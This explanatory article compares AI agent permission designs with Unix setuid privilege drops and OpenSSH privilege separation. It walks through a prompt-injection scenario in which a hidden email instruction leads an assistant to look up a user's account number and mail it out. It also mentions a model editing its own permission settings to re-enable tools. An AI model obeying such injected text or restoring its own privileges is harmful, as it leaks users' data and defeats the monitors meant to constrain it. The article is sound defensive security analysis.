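# Temporary and Permanent Privilege Reduction for AI Agents: Lessons from Privilege Separation

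## What agents are allowed to do, and how long a restriction lasts

Privilege reduction is a computer security technique in which a program gives up, or loses, the permissions it does not need for its present work, so that an attacker who takes control of it gains less. Operating systems have relied on it since the 1970s. Developers now apply it to AI agents too, because an agent may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in the text it reads. Designers can make the restriction last for one task or make it permanent.

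### Agents, contexts and sessions

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the runtime, turns some of that text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is software that the model can call by name, for instance to search the web, read a file or send an email. The runtime gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, the runtime executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or reaches a step limit.

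Most useful tools act on a person's real accounts, so the runtime also holds that person's credentials, such as passwords, access keys and a logged-in mailbox. When the agent sends an email, the mail server receives that person's login and has no way to determine who decided to send the message.

The model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next action. According to Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, it contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and every earlier tool call with its result. A session is a stretch of work that shares one context, and it ends when the runtime discards that context. The formal model in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) marks this boundary with an explicit command, NewSession, and records only the untrusted text the agent has read in the current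 session. Many agents also keep files or notes after the session ends.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads as data contains instructions that the model follows. The attacker needs no password or access to the agent's machine, only a way to put text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness to a lack of separation between instructions and data. An ordinary processor can mark a region of memory as data and block the execution of anything stored there. A language model has no equivalent because it predicts its next action from the whole context, and any part of that context can influence the result. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents, including the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.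 Developers often add a standing instruction to ignore commands found in documents, but later text can override it because the instruction is also just text in that context.

Prompt injection is now used in real attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and their AI assistants. Boero (2026), in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, draws on five experts at a French security conference and describes a threat that even the best models cannot yet fend off. Filters and special training often fail against a determined attacker. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks that adapt to the defence got past twelve recent defences. A cautious designer therefore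 assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limits what it can do when that happens.

### Privilege and least privilege

A privilege is a permission to perform an operation on a resource, such as sending email from an account or writing to a file. The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the privileges its present job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which asked that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They expected this to limit the damage from an accident or error and to reduce the number of programs to audit after a misuse.

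The idea is slightly older. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, Saltzer (1973) credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. In this memo on Multics, an early multi-user operating system, Saltzer reports finding no case where the principle seriously conflicted with what the system was supposed to do. Such conflicts are easy to find with AI agents. For example, an assistant that answers email from strangers has to read untrusted text and send mail as parts of the same job.

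Early agents mostly did not follow the principle of least privilege. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that agents by default had full access to their data and could call any of their tools at any time, even when their context contained an attacker's text. Since then, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has told developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has told deployers not to run agents with administrator privileges. Google's guidance goes further and calls for permissions to change with the agent's current task and the user's current intent, rather than stay at a minimum the developer sets once.

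If permissions are to follow the task, somebody has to decide when to remove and restore each one. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described this problem with files. An owner may withdraw a user's access while the user has the file open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may ruin the work in progress.

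### Three time patterns

Suppose Alice has an email assistant with three tools, which let it read her inbox, look up her account number, and send mail in her name. (This adapts an example of Dongol's in which the data leaks through a web request.) A stranger sends Alice a message that contains, below the ordinary text, an instruction to look up the account number and mail it to the stranger's address. Alice asks the assistant to summarize her new mail and, a few minutes later, to reply to her colleague Bob.

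Without restrictions, a model that obeys the message makes two extra calls, a lookup and a send, before it writes the summary. Both calls use Alice's credentials, and both succeed. Alice gets her summary and may not notice anything wrong.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) divides an agent's tools into those that read, which injections arrive through, and those with side effects, which attackers want to use. In Alice's assistant, injections arrive through the inbox reader, and attackers want to use the sending tool. There are three ways to restrict the sending tool over time.

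A temporary drop gives up a privilege while keeping a way to take it back. For example, the assistant can normally send messages, but its runtime turns sending off before the assistant opens the stranger's message and turns it back on once the summary is done.

After a permanent drop, the same process or session can never regain the privilege. The runtime switches sending off before the message arrives in the context, and nothing later in the session can switch it back on.

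With time-limited elevation, also known as just-in-time access, the assistant starts without the power to send, receives it for the reply to Bob, and loses it once the reply has been sent. The Unix command sudo and the User Account Control prompt in Windows work similarly, and can give administrative rights to a single command or program.

| Can the assistant send mail? | Start of session | Reading the stranger's message | Replying to Bob | Afterwards |
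|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary drop | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent drop | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time-limited elevation | No | No | Yes | No |

Temporary drop and time-limited elevation are identical in the two middle columns. They differ in the outer columns, which show the default state, and the default matters most when a programmer makes a mistake. If the programmer of a temporary drop forgets the step that switches sending off, the assistant reads the stranger's message with sending enabled. Every task still works, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. If the programmer of an elevation scheme forgets the step that grants sending, Bob's reply fails and Alice complains. Saltzer and Schroeder favored basing access on permission instead of exclusion for this reason. A mistake in a permission-based system tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake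 in an exclusion-based system tends to allow it.

Elevation can fail silently too, when nobody revokes a grant. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that starts with access to one source file and its test, and receives access to a second file for part of the task. When that part ends, the agent should return to its initial scope. The title refers to any access to the second file that remains after that point.

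The two patterns also differ in who can restore a privilege. In a temporary drop, the program that gave up the privilege can recover it on its own, as a Unix program does with its saved user ID. In elevation, the user or a monitor (trusted code outside the model that allows or refuses the model's requests) decides each time. An agent that can approve its own requests for elevation effectively has a temporary drop, because it can recover the privilege without outside approval.

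### What the injection achieves

Under the temporary drop, the injected lookup succeeds and puts the account number in the context, because the runtime withdrew only the ability to send email. The injected send fails. Once the summary is finished, the runtime restores sending, and Alice asks for the reply to Bob while the stranger's instruction and her account number are both still in the context. A model can obey an instruction some time after reading it, and Dongol's threat model explicitly includes this case, so the model can still send out the number a few minutes later. If the model can operate the switch itself, say by editing a settings file, the attacker doesn't even need to wait, since the hidden text can instruct the model to restore sending first and then send the email.

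Under the permanent drop, every attempt to send fails for the rest of the session, so Bob gets no reply from this session either. A monitor rule is a fence if it withdraws every tool an injection could call, at or before the first untrusted read. The model still writes the summary, so the stranger's text can influence what Alice reads there, perhaps steering her towards a fraudulent link. The drop is permanent only within the session, and tomorrow's session starts with sending enabled.

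Under time-limited elevation, the assistant has no sending privilege to misuse while it reads. The risk begins when the privilege is granted. If Alice's approval permits one outgoing email of any kind, a model with the stranger's text still in its context can use that approval to send the account number. Dongol works through a similar case, in which the injected message uses up the approval and the monitor then refuses the genuine reply. For Alice, this would mean that the account number leaks and her reply is not sent. Still, the approval allows only one email, whereas the temporary drop leaves sending available for the rest of the session.

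### Four questions about any restriction

The names of the patterns omit many details that determine whether a restriction works. Four questions reveal these details, both for an old Unix program and for Alice's assistant.

1. What is withdrawn? Taking away the lookup tool sounds sensible, but it achieves nothing if the account number is already in the context. In Dongol's version of the example it is, since the agent looks the number up before it opens the email. Taking away sending blocks that route and leaves any other outgoing channel, such as fetching a web address, as it was.

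2. Who can restore it? The answer has to cover indirect routes. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user named O'Hara and a file X. To learn whether O'Hara could ever read the file, one must check O'Hara's present access, then whether O'Hara may change the file's access rules, then whether O'Hara may change who is allowed to change them, and so on. For an agent, the same search runs through every tool that can write to a configuration file.

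3. What state survives until the privilege returns? The context may survive, and once it has taken in a stranger's text it is tainted, that is, possibly influenced by untrusted content. Stored notes and files may survive as well. So may old approvals: Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected seventeen security advisories from three agent products, and in five of them an approval outlived the facts it rested on, for instance because somebody had rewritten the approved script. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that a permission for one purpose can silently broaden to cover another, and that agents which handle one task at a time escape this only because their permissions reset between tasks.

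4. What does the restriction cost? For Alice the permanent drop costs the reply to Bob. Security proofs can miss this kind of loss completely. Dongol calls an agent secure if it leaks nothing beyond what a reference agent, one that never obeys untrusted text, would leak under the same monitor. The reference agent loses the sending tool too, so the comparison registers no harm, and a monitor that refuses every call passes trivially. Whether the agent can still do its job needs a separate test.

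## Setuid programs: giving up root for a while or for good

Decades before AI agents existed, Unix programmers had to choose between dropping privileges temporarily and dropping them permanently. Every Unix user has a number, the user ID, and every running program (a process) carries user IDs that determine which files it may open. User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator, who may open any file. A process normally takes the ID of the user who starts it, but some everyday jobs need more access than that user has. For example, a user who changes her password has to alter a system file that only root may write to.

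Dennis Ritchie of Bell Laboratories solved this problem by adding a setuid bit to program files. When someone starts a program that has the bit set, the process gets the privileges of the file's owner instead of those of the person who started it. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) reports that Bell Laboratories applied for a patent in 1973 and received it in 1979. The password-changing command passwd uses the setuid bit. *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, 2008) describes another example, a Mahjongg game that has to update a high-score file players must not be able to edit themselves.

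Any user can start a setuid program and feed it any input. If root owns the program, one exploitable bug can give that user control of the whole machine. Careful programmers therefore make the program give up root privileges whenever it isn't using them.

### Three user IDs

A modern Unix process has three user IDs. The real ID identifies the person who started the process. The kernel checks the effective ID in most access decisions. The saved ID stores an earlier ID so the process can switch back to it.

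Suppose user 1000 starts a setuid program that belongs to root. The kernel puts root's ID in both the effective and the saved slot, and the program can then move through these states:

| State | Real | Effective | Saved | Acts as root now | Can act as root later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just started | 1000 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary drop | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Restored | 1000 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
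| Permanent drop | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | No | No |

After the temporary drop, the process opens files as user 1000, and only the saved slot still holds root's 0. The process can copy that 0 back into the effective slot at any time without approval. After the permanent drop, no slot holds a 0, so the process can't restore root this way. The permanent drop applies only to that process, since user 1000 can start the program again and get a new process at (1000,0,0).

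### Why programs needed root back

Early Unix had no saved ID. A process had a real and an effective ID and one system call (a request to the kernel), also named setuid, for changing them. A process that used this call to give up root could not get it back.

This was a nuisance for programs that work partly for the system and partly for the user. Bellovin (2005), in *I'm paranoid, but am I paranoid enough?*, gives the example of the print command lpr, which needs special permission to write into the print queue but should read only files that its user may read. If lpr runs as root the whole time, a user can make it print somebody else's private file. The early workaround was a call named access, which a program running as root used to check whether the real user could read a file before opening it. Between the check and the opening, the user could replace the harmless file with a link to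 a protected one. Torek (1995), in *Re: UIDs*, a Usenet post on the history of these calls, describes access as virtually useless. With a temporary drop, lpr becomes user 1000 just long enough to open the file, then takes its privileges back. The kernel checks permission as part of opening the file, which removes the gap.

Two branches of Unix added temporary privilege drops in different ways. 4.2BSD let a process swap its real and effective IDs and later swap them back. Torek notes that a program could easily swap an odd number of times and end up with the wrong identity. AT&T's System V added the saved ID, but at first the setuid call kept its old behaviour for processes running as root, so the processes that most needed a temporary drop couldn't make one. Casper Dik of Sun Microsystems replied in the same thread that System V Release 4 had fixed this, though a setuid program owned by an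 ordinary user still couldn't give up its privileges for good.

4.4BSD later adopted the saved ID, and some newer systems added a call, setresuid, that sets all three IDs directly. POSIX, the common Unix standard, requires every system to support the saved ID, according to the rationale in the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *SETUID(3P)*. The old setuid call stayed in use, with rules that differed between systems.

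### Mistakes and takeovers

*How To Write a Setuid Program* (Bishop, 1987) treats setuid as a way to lend privileges for a limited time. It starts from the rule that a programmer should minimize the damage from a break-in. A program should run under the least dangerous ID that will do the job and reset its effective ID before it starts any other program. One site had set its games to run as root, and some of them let the player open a command shell, which also ran as root. If the games had run under a separate user named "games", the same hole would have exposed only the games.

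Tsafrir and colleagues distinguish two purposes that this advice combines. A program should hold the privileged identity as rarely and briefly as possible to limit the harm from its own mistakes, and temporary drops are enough for this. It should also give up the identity permanently as soon as it no longer needs it, so that an attacker who takes control of the process can't resume it.

The difference comes from who is running the code. Suppose a bug makes the program try to delete the wrong file while its IDs are (1000,1000,0). The kernel checks the effective ID and refuses unless user 1000 is allowed to delete that file. The temporary drop works because the bug doesn't call the restore function.

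Now suppose the attacker uses a buffer overflow, in which overlong input overwrites part of the process's memory and makes the processor run instructions the attacker supplied. Because those instructions run inside the process, they can make the same system calls as the original program. One call changes (1000,1000,0) back to (1000,0,0), which restores root privileges. Bellovin warns in his slides that "injected code can reassume privileges, too". The same call fails at (1000,1000,1000), so the attacker has only user 1000's privileges.

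The online guide *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* points out that an attacker may trick a program into writing to the wrong file without running any code of their own. Dropping privileges temporarily also stops this kind of attack, because the program is still running its own code, which would not restore root at that moment. The guide recommends dropping privileges permanently as early as possible, and temporarily wherever the program will still need them.

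A setuid program often needs its privilege again after giving it up. The Mahjongg game writes its score at the end, so it has to keep a way back to the privileged identity throughout the game, while the player is giving it input. If it drops the privilege permanently at the start, it can't record the score.

In *PrivAnalyzer*, Criswell, Zhou and colleagues (2019) measured how long real programs stay exposed like this. Their tool uses a newer Linux feature that splits root's power into separate privileges, each of which a process can switch off temporarily or remove for good. They assumed that an attacker could switch any privilege back on unless the program had removed it, and they tested five programs that a compiler had modified to remove each privilege after its last use. The network tool ping had removed all its privileges after about 3% of its run. But passwd and su, a command for switching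 to another user, needed powerful privileges near the end of their runs. An attacker who took over either program could have read and written sensitive device files, such as the one that exposes the machine's memory, for 97% of passwd's run and 88% of su's.

Small changes to the code brought these figures down to 4% and 1%. For passwd, Criswell and colleagues gave the password file its own owner, so the program no longer needed root's powers to update it. For su, they stored the target user's ID in the saved slot early on and then removed the program's power to become any other user. The revised su still makes a temporary drop, but the identity it can return to is now an ordinary user's. The 1% figure is partly an assumption, because for most of su's run the automated search for two of the attacks timed out, and Criswell and colleagues counted those attacks as impossible.

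### Drops that did not happen

Permanently giving up root limits the damage from a takeover only if the drop succeeds. Chen and colleagues studied what the ID-changing calls do on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. Reading the kernels' source code by hand was slow and error-prone, so they built a finite-state model, which lists every state a process can be in and where each call leads from there.

A state is a triple of IDs. With 32-bit IDs there are 2^96 possible triples, far too many to examine. But the kernels only copy IDs, set them to zero, and compare them with each other and with zero, so it doesn't matter whether an ordinary user's ID is 100 or 200. With root and one ordinary user, each slot holds either 0 or the user's ID, x, which leaves 2^3 = 8 states. A test program built a model in a few seconds by putting a process into each state, making every possible call, and recording the resulting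 triple.

The models showed that setuid behaves differently on the three systems. A program that has temporarily dropped root might have the IDs (1000,1000,0) and call setuid(1000) to make the drop permanent. FreeBSD changes all three IDs, giving (1000,1000,1000). Linux and Solaris change all three only if the effective ID is 0. Here it is 1000, so they set only the effective ID, which is already 1000, and the process stays at (1000,1000,0). The call reports success on all three systems. A programmer who tested the program only on FreeBSD would have no hint that an attacker could still regain root on Linux.

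The model also exposed a bug in the Linux kernel, which Linux developers confirmed. Linux gives each process a fourth ID, the fsuid, for access to files. It normally follows the effective ID, and the kernel was supposed to guarantee that it could be 0 only if at least one of the other three was. That way, a program written for other systems could drop root completely without handling the fsuid. But setresuid updated the fsuid only when the effective ID changed. A process could change its real and effective IDs to x, set the fsuid back to 0, and then change the saved ID to x. It could then still open files as root, even though its real, effective, and saved IDs were all x.

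Version 8.10.1 of the mail program sendmail ran as a setuid program with root's privileges. Before doing anything risky for a user, it called setuid with the user's own ID to drop root for good. On Linux, that call changes all three of a process's user IDs (real, effective and saved) only if the process also holds a separate permission to change IDs. A kernel bug let an attacker start sendmail without that permission. The call then changed the effective ID but left the saved ID at 0, root's ID, and still reported success. Anyone who then took over sendmail, say through a buffer overflow, could restore root's privileges.

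Sendmail's developers later removed root from the program. From version 8.12.0 it ran with the privileges of a special group named smmsp, which could write to the mail queue. (Processes have real, effective and saved group IDs, much like their user IDs.) Sendmail still tried to drop this privilege permanently before risky work, using the group version of the same call. But that call clears the saved group ID only if the process's effective user ID is 0. Because Sendmail no longer ran as root, smmsp stayed in its saved group ID, and an attacker could restore it. The change still limited the damage, since the attacker now gained the mail queue's group instead of control of the whole machine.

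### Checking the drop

In both sendmail cases the call reported success, so checking its return code would not have helped. Chen and colleagues recommend that, after a permanent drop, a program also check that all three IDs have the intended values and that an attempt to restore root fails. They also wrote three replacement functions, named for a temporary drop, a permanent drop and a restoration, so that programmers could state what they wanted without knowing each system's rules. As a trial, they used these functions to replace all fifteen ID-changing calls in the remote-login program OpenSSH.

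These functions covered only user IDs. Tsafrir and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that *Setuid Demystified* had left out supplementary groups, the additional groups a user belongs to, which also give access to files. A process that changes its user and group IDs but keeps root's supplementary groups still has some of its old privileges. The file-copying program rsync once had this flaw, according to the *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*.

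The 2008 procedure changes the supplementary groups first, then the group IDs and finally the user IDs, because a process that has given up root may no longer be able to change its groups. It then reads them all back and stops the program if any are wrong, since returning an error instead could leave the process running with a half-changed identity. Bishop had also urged setuid programs to stop when something unexpected happens. Early versions of su instead gave the user root if they couldn't open the password file, on the assumption that the system was badly broken and the user needed to repair it.

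Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new failed drop to see how common they still were, and found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim. A function meant to change Exim's identity permanently relied on setuid to update all three IDs. On Linux, Solaris and AIX, setuid would not do this if Exim was running without root. An attacker who took over Exim could have regained its special privileges and read all the mail on the system.

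Dittmer (2014), in *The UNIX Process Identity Crisis*, found faults in the earlier replacement functions and proposed another set. Dittmer also disputed how far the POSIX standard was to blame, arguing that its definitions of two of the three standardized calls are consistent and unambiguous. The error later recurred in the command shell Bash. According to Ubuntu's vulnerability notice *CVE-2019-18276* (2019), Bash dropped its effective ID but not its saved ID, so an attacker who could run commands in the shell could load code that regained the privilege. The flaw mattered only where Bash had been made a setuid program, which Ubuntu does not do.

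### Removing the setuid bit

In 1995, Torek thought the best solution was to abolish setuid programs, as the experimental operating system Plan 9 had done, and have separate helper processes act for users. But Torek considered setuid too deeply embedded in Unix to remove. OpenSSH later used a similar design, splitting itself into privileged and unprivileged processes.

Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Techniques to Obviate Setuid-to-Root Binaries*, showed that most of the need for setuid-to-root programs could be removed. They noticed that many of these programs need root only because the kernel's rules are too coarse. For example, an administrator can list the disks that ordinary users may attach to the file system, but the kernel lets only root attach them. The mount command therefore runs as root and checks the list itself, so a bug anywhere in mount puts all of root's powers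 at risk. Their modified Linux, Protego, moves the list into the kernel, which lets an ordinary process attach any disk on it, so mount no longer needs special privileges.

Protego did this for the 28 most widely installed setuid-root programs. About 89.5% of the Debian and Ubuntu systems surveyed had no setuid-root programs besides these. Jain and colleagues found 618 recorded vulnerabilities in the 28 programs, 40 of which had let an attacker become root. In all 40 cases, the vulnerable code would run without privilege on Protego. The redesign removed privilege from a net 12,717 lines of code and required 715 lines of kernel changes. It slowed the system by at most 7.4% in their tests.

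The low share, 40 in 618, is also evidence for dropping privileges, because Jain and colleagues attribute it mostly to programs that drop root after their last privileged call. But they did not compare programs with and without such drops, so the size of the effect is unknown. Protego was a prototype, and 91 less common setuid programs remained. Most of these seemed to need only refinements to Protego's existing rules, though Jain and colleagues judged this from documentation, without testing. New setuid programs also kept appearing, and Ubuntu had added 21 in three years even as the total fell.

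Jeon, Rhee and Kim (2019) took a less drastic approach that keeps setuid but restricts use of the restore function. Their system learns the circumstances in which a program legitimately makes its ID-changing calls and blocks those calls in any others. A hijacked process may still have a 0 in its saved user ID slot, but it can no longer switch back to root at will.

### From the saved ID to the model's context

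In Alice's email assistant, the saved ID corresponds to the mailbox login that the runtime still holds and the switch that re-enables the sending tool. The analogy is close if the model can operate the switch, because an attacker can then restore sending through the model, just as injected code can restore root at (1000,1000,0). GitHub Copilot once had this weakness because it could edit the settings file that controlled its own permissions.

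An assistant is safer than a setuid program if only the runtime can switch its permission to send on and off. A hijacked Unix process runs the attacker's code and can still restore root, and an ordinary kernel cannot distinguish a legitimate restoration from a malicious one. An attacker who controls a model controls only the text it produces. The runtime decides which tool calls to accept, and it can leave out any tool that restores the permission.

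But the attacker may not need to restore any privileges, because the stranger's instruction is still in the context when the runtime turns sending back on for the reply to Bob. By contrast, when a user tricks a setuid program into trying to open a protected file during a temporary drop, the kernel refuses, and normally nothing remains in the program that would make it try again once it regains root. Prompt injection is like that trick because it works through data alone, but it is also like a takeover because it can redirect the program to do anything its tools allow, and can keep doing so.

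Restarting helps in both settings. A new run of a setuid program begins at (1000,0,0), with root available but none of the injected code in its memory. Likewise, a new session gives Alice's assistant its sending tool back without the stranger's message in the context, as long as nothing carries the message over.

Information the program has already obtained is harder to withdraw. Changing a process's IDs does not close the files it opened as root, and Bishop warned that a setuid program passes its open files on to any program it starts unless it closes them first. The account number likewise stays in the assistant's context after the assistant's permissions are reduced. A programmer can have the setuid program close a file, but to remove the number, the runtime has to discard or rewrite the context, along with anything the model has written that repeats it.

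The advice to verify that privileges have been dropped applies only partly to agents. A Unix program can check whether it can still become root by looking at its real, effective and saved user IDs. Similarly, a developer can check that sending is off by having the runtime attempt a send during the restricted period and confirming that it fails. But inspecting the context can't establish that the model will ignore every instruction a stranger left in it.

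## OpenSSH: splitting a server into privileged and unprivileged processes

SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection, and OpenSSH is a free, very widely used implementation of it. On the server, a program named sshd waits for connections and accepts data from anyone who can reach the machine, before they prove who they are. Until 2002, the process that read this data ran as root for as long as the connection lasted, so one bug in the code that parsed incoming packets could give an unauthenticated attacker full control of the machine.

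A setuid program should give up root permanently as soon as it no longer needs it. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) explains why sshd cannot do this while a connection is open. It needs root to start a process with the user's privileges, to create a terminal for the user and to clean it up afterwards. It also has to prove the server's identity again whenever the two sides renew their encryption keys, which can happen at any time. If sshd dropped root only temporarily, its saved user ID would still be 0, and code injected by an attacker could use that to regain root.

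Provos and colleagues therefore divided the work between two processes, a design they called privilege separation. One process keeps root throughout and never handles the network data, while the other handles that data and has no way to become root.

### The monitor and its child

When a connection arrives, sshd starts a root process for it, called the monitor. The monitor forks, creating a copy of itself called the child. Before reading anything from the network, the child confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files, and switches to user and group IDs that nothing else uses. In OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2005), the directory is /var/empty and the user is a locked account named sshd.

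From then on, the child handles all communication with the client. When it needs something that only root can do, it sends the monitor a short message over a private channel, with a number for the type of request. If the monitor currently allows that type of request, it carries it out and returns the result. Most requests only return information, such as whether a password is correct. When the child needs a terminal, which it can't open itself, the monitor opens the device and passes the child a file descriptor, the reference through which a Unix process uses an open file.

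The monitor checks the password itself, so it can distinguish a client who has logged in from one who hasn't. If sshd were left in one piece and the operating system restricted it from outside, the restriction couldn't make this distinction, because it would have no access to the program's internal state. It would have to permit everything a logged-in user might need, and an attacker who took over sshd before login could do all of it.

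### Requests that expire

The monitor works as a state machine that accepts different requests from the child at different stages of the login. At first, the child may request help only with the key exchange, in which the client and server agree on encryption keys. After that, it may only request a lookup of the name of the user who wants to log in. After the lookup, the monitor accepts requests to check a password or another proof of identity.

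FreeBSD's *monitor.c*, in a revision from December 2024, still follows this plan. It has one table of requests for the time before login and another for the time after, and a flag that disables a request once the child has used it. These are some of the entries:

| Request to the monitor | Before login | After login |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a key exchange | Once | Repeatedly |
| Look up a user name | Once | Never |
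| Check a password | Until too many attempts fail | Never |
| Create a terminal | Never | If the login's settings allow it |

After login, the child process loses some authority as well as gaining some. A process that serves a logged-in user has no reason to test passwords, so the monitor stops testing them. Until then, the monitor counts failed attempts itself, because an attacker who controlled the child could otherwise guess passwords without limit.

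When the monitor receives an invalid request, it terminates, which ends the connection. AI agent runtimes are usually less strict. They return a refusal to the model as a tool result, and the model can then try another approach.

The monitor's own safety depended on the order of requests. PAM, a system of plug-in login methods, requires several requests in sequence. Canonical's *CVE-2015-6564* (2015) describes a flaw that an attacker who controlled the child could trigger by sending the last request early, making the monitor use memory it had already released. OpenSSH's *release 7.4* (2016) enforced the order of login requests more strictly and refused requests for login methods that the administrator had not enabled.

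### Signatures without the key

A server proves its identity with a private host key. During the key exchange, it signs a hash of all the values the two sides have exchanged, and the client checks the signature with the server's public key. The child runs the key exchange, so the obvious design would give it the private key.

Provos and colleagues instead let the child request a signature. The child sends the hash to the monitor, which returns the signed result. The child cannot access the key, and it can make this request only once before login.

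The monitor can end the child's authority at any moment by refusing to sign. But an attacker who has copied the key can impersonate the server from another machine long after the connection has closed, and the administrator can only replace the key and tell every client. A hijacked child can still misuse the signature request, since it chooses the hash. At worst, that one signature might let the attacker pose as the server in one other key exchange. Since *release 10.5* (2026), OpenSSH has also limited signing after login. When a client asks the server to prove that it owns its host keys, each key can sign at most once per request.

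Alice's email assistant already handles her mailbox password this way, but the lookup tool puts her account number straight into the model's context. If a tool instead entered the number in her bank's form and returned only "done", the model could use the number without being able to repeat it.

### A new process for the logged-in user

After a successful login, the child needs the user's privileges: Alice's files, if Alice has logged in. On Unix, only root can change a process to another user's ID, and the child isn't root. Provos and colleagues solved this by ending the child and starting another process in its place. OpenBSD's *sshd-session.c* (2026) contains a recent version of the second half of this procedure. Together the steps are:

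1. The child exports its state, the information needed to continue the connection, to the monitor and exits.
2. The monitor forks a new process, which at first has root and copies of the private host keys.
3. The new process replaces its private keys with public ones.
4. It permanently changes its identity to that of the user.
5. Only now does it load the exported state. A comment in the code marks the point: "It is safe now to apply the key state".

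Provos and colleagues adopted this procedure because Unix offered no portable alternative, but it also improves security. The process that gains the user's privileges is never the one that communicated with the unauthenticated client. Any code an attacker injected into the first child disappears when that child exits. By contrast, a setuid program that restores its saved ID gives root back to the same process that has been reading hostile input.

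But the new process has to continue an encrypted connection that is already in progress, so it needs the encryption keys, the counters for packets sent and received, any buffered network data, and the compression state. An attacker who controlled the child could have written any of these.

Two precautions limit the harm such state can cause. The child exports most of it as typed data, with a defined format and length for each item, so the new process builds its own structures from the values instead of taking over a block of the old process's memory. The monitor also passes this data on without unpacking it, so malformed data can't trigger an unpacking bug in the root process.

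Compression was an exception because its library, zlib, builds a dictionary from everything sent so far and keeps it in its own structures, which OpenSSH could not easily turn into typed data. Provos and colleagues instead put these structures in memory that the child shared with the monitor. This became a weakness more than a decade later, because some compilers could remove bounds checks when optimizing the code that managed the shared memory, which might have let a hijacked child attack the monitor. The developers removed pre-login compression from the server in release 7.4, calling it "clearly a bad idea" in hindsight. Typed state also needed more work, and OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) introduced stricter encoding and validation of the connection state that its processes pass to each other.

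### Whose data and whose privileges

An attacker who takes over the child and logs in with their own account could fill the exported state with values that exploit a bug in the new process. The exploit would give them only that account's privileges, which they already had, unless the administrator has limited the account to certain commands. In that case, the exploit might get around the limit.

Provos and colleagues considered a design that avoids exporting state. In this design, the first child stays alive after login to keep encrypting and decrypting, and the monitor starts a second child with the user's privileges to run the user's commands. They rejected it mainly because it adds a process and extra copying but little security, since after login the attacker could already run commands as that user.

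This reasoning works because the person who supplied the dangerous data is also the person who receives the privileges. In Alice's case, a stranger wrote the email, but the power to send mail is Alice's. If her runtime ended the session that read the email, started a new one with sending enabled, and copied the old context into it, it would repeat OpenSSH's procedure without the condition that makes it safe. Passing only typed data between sessions helps if the type leaves no room for instructions, as with a meeting date, but a free-text summary can still carry the stranger's instruction. The rejected design, in which the exposed process never gets the user's privileges, looks much better for agents than it did for SSH, and some agent designs now use a version of it.

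OpenSSH's monitor must establish the user's identity through its own check, not take it from the child. OpenSSH 7.0, released in 2015, fixed a flaw in which the monitor did not do this. An attacker who had compromised the child and had valid login credentials could exploit the monitor's PAM support to impersonate other users.

### How much the separation contained

Provos and colleagues counted the source code that still ran with privilege, including the libraries OpenSSH relied on. They found 8,391 lines with privilege (32%) and 17,589 without. In OpenSSH's own code, the privileged share was about a quarter. They made what they called a back-of-the-envelope estimate that two thirds of new programming errors would no longer lead to root access. This estimate assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, which is a large assumption.

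Their better evidence was five serious bugs in OpenSSH and its libraries. Three could give root to an attacker who had not logged in: an integer overflow in packet processing, a memory error in zlib, and a flaw in one of the login methods. The other two let a logged-in user become root. All five were in code that separation moves out of the root process, so an attacker would have gained only control of an unprivileged child process or, after login, the user's own privileges. Provos and colleagues inferred this from where the faulty code runs, and didn't report attacking a separated server. The zlib bug is especially strong evidence for separation because no audit of OpenSSH's own source code could have found it.

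They also noted that a hijacked child process could still use up the machine's memory and processing time, and could open network connections to nearby computers, some of which might trust the machine because of its address.

Splitting the server took relatively little code and did not noticeably slow it. The change modified about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and copying ten megabytes took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989, both within the variation between runs. Each login needed one more process. Users could still do everything they could before, which is rare with a permanent restriction. This was possible because, although the child permanently gives up root, another process keeps it and handles the operations that require it.

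### regreSSHion and the division of sshd

Privilege separation was on by default in OpenSSH for almost 15 years before *release 7.5* (2017) made it mandatory. The advisory *regreSSHion* (2024), from the security company Qualys, describes a flaw that let attackers gain root without logging in, because the faulty code ran in the privileged part of sshd, outside any sandbox.

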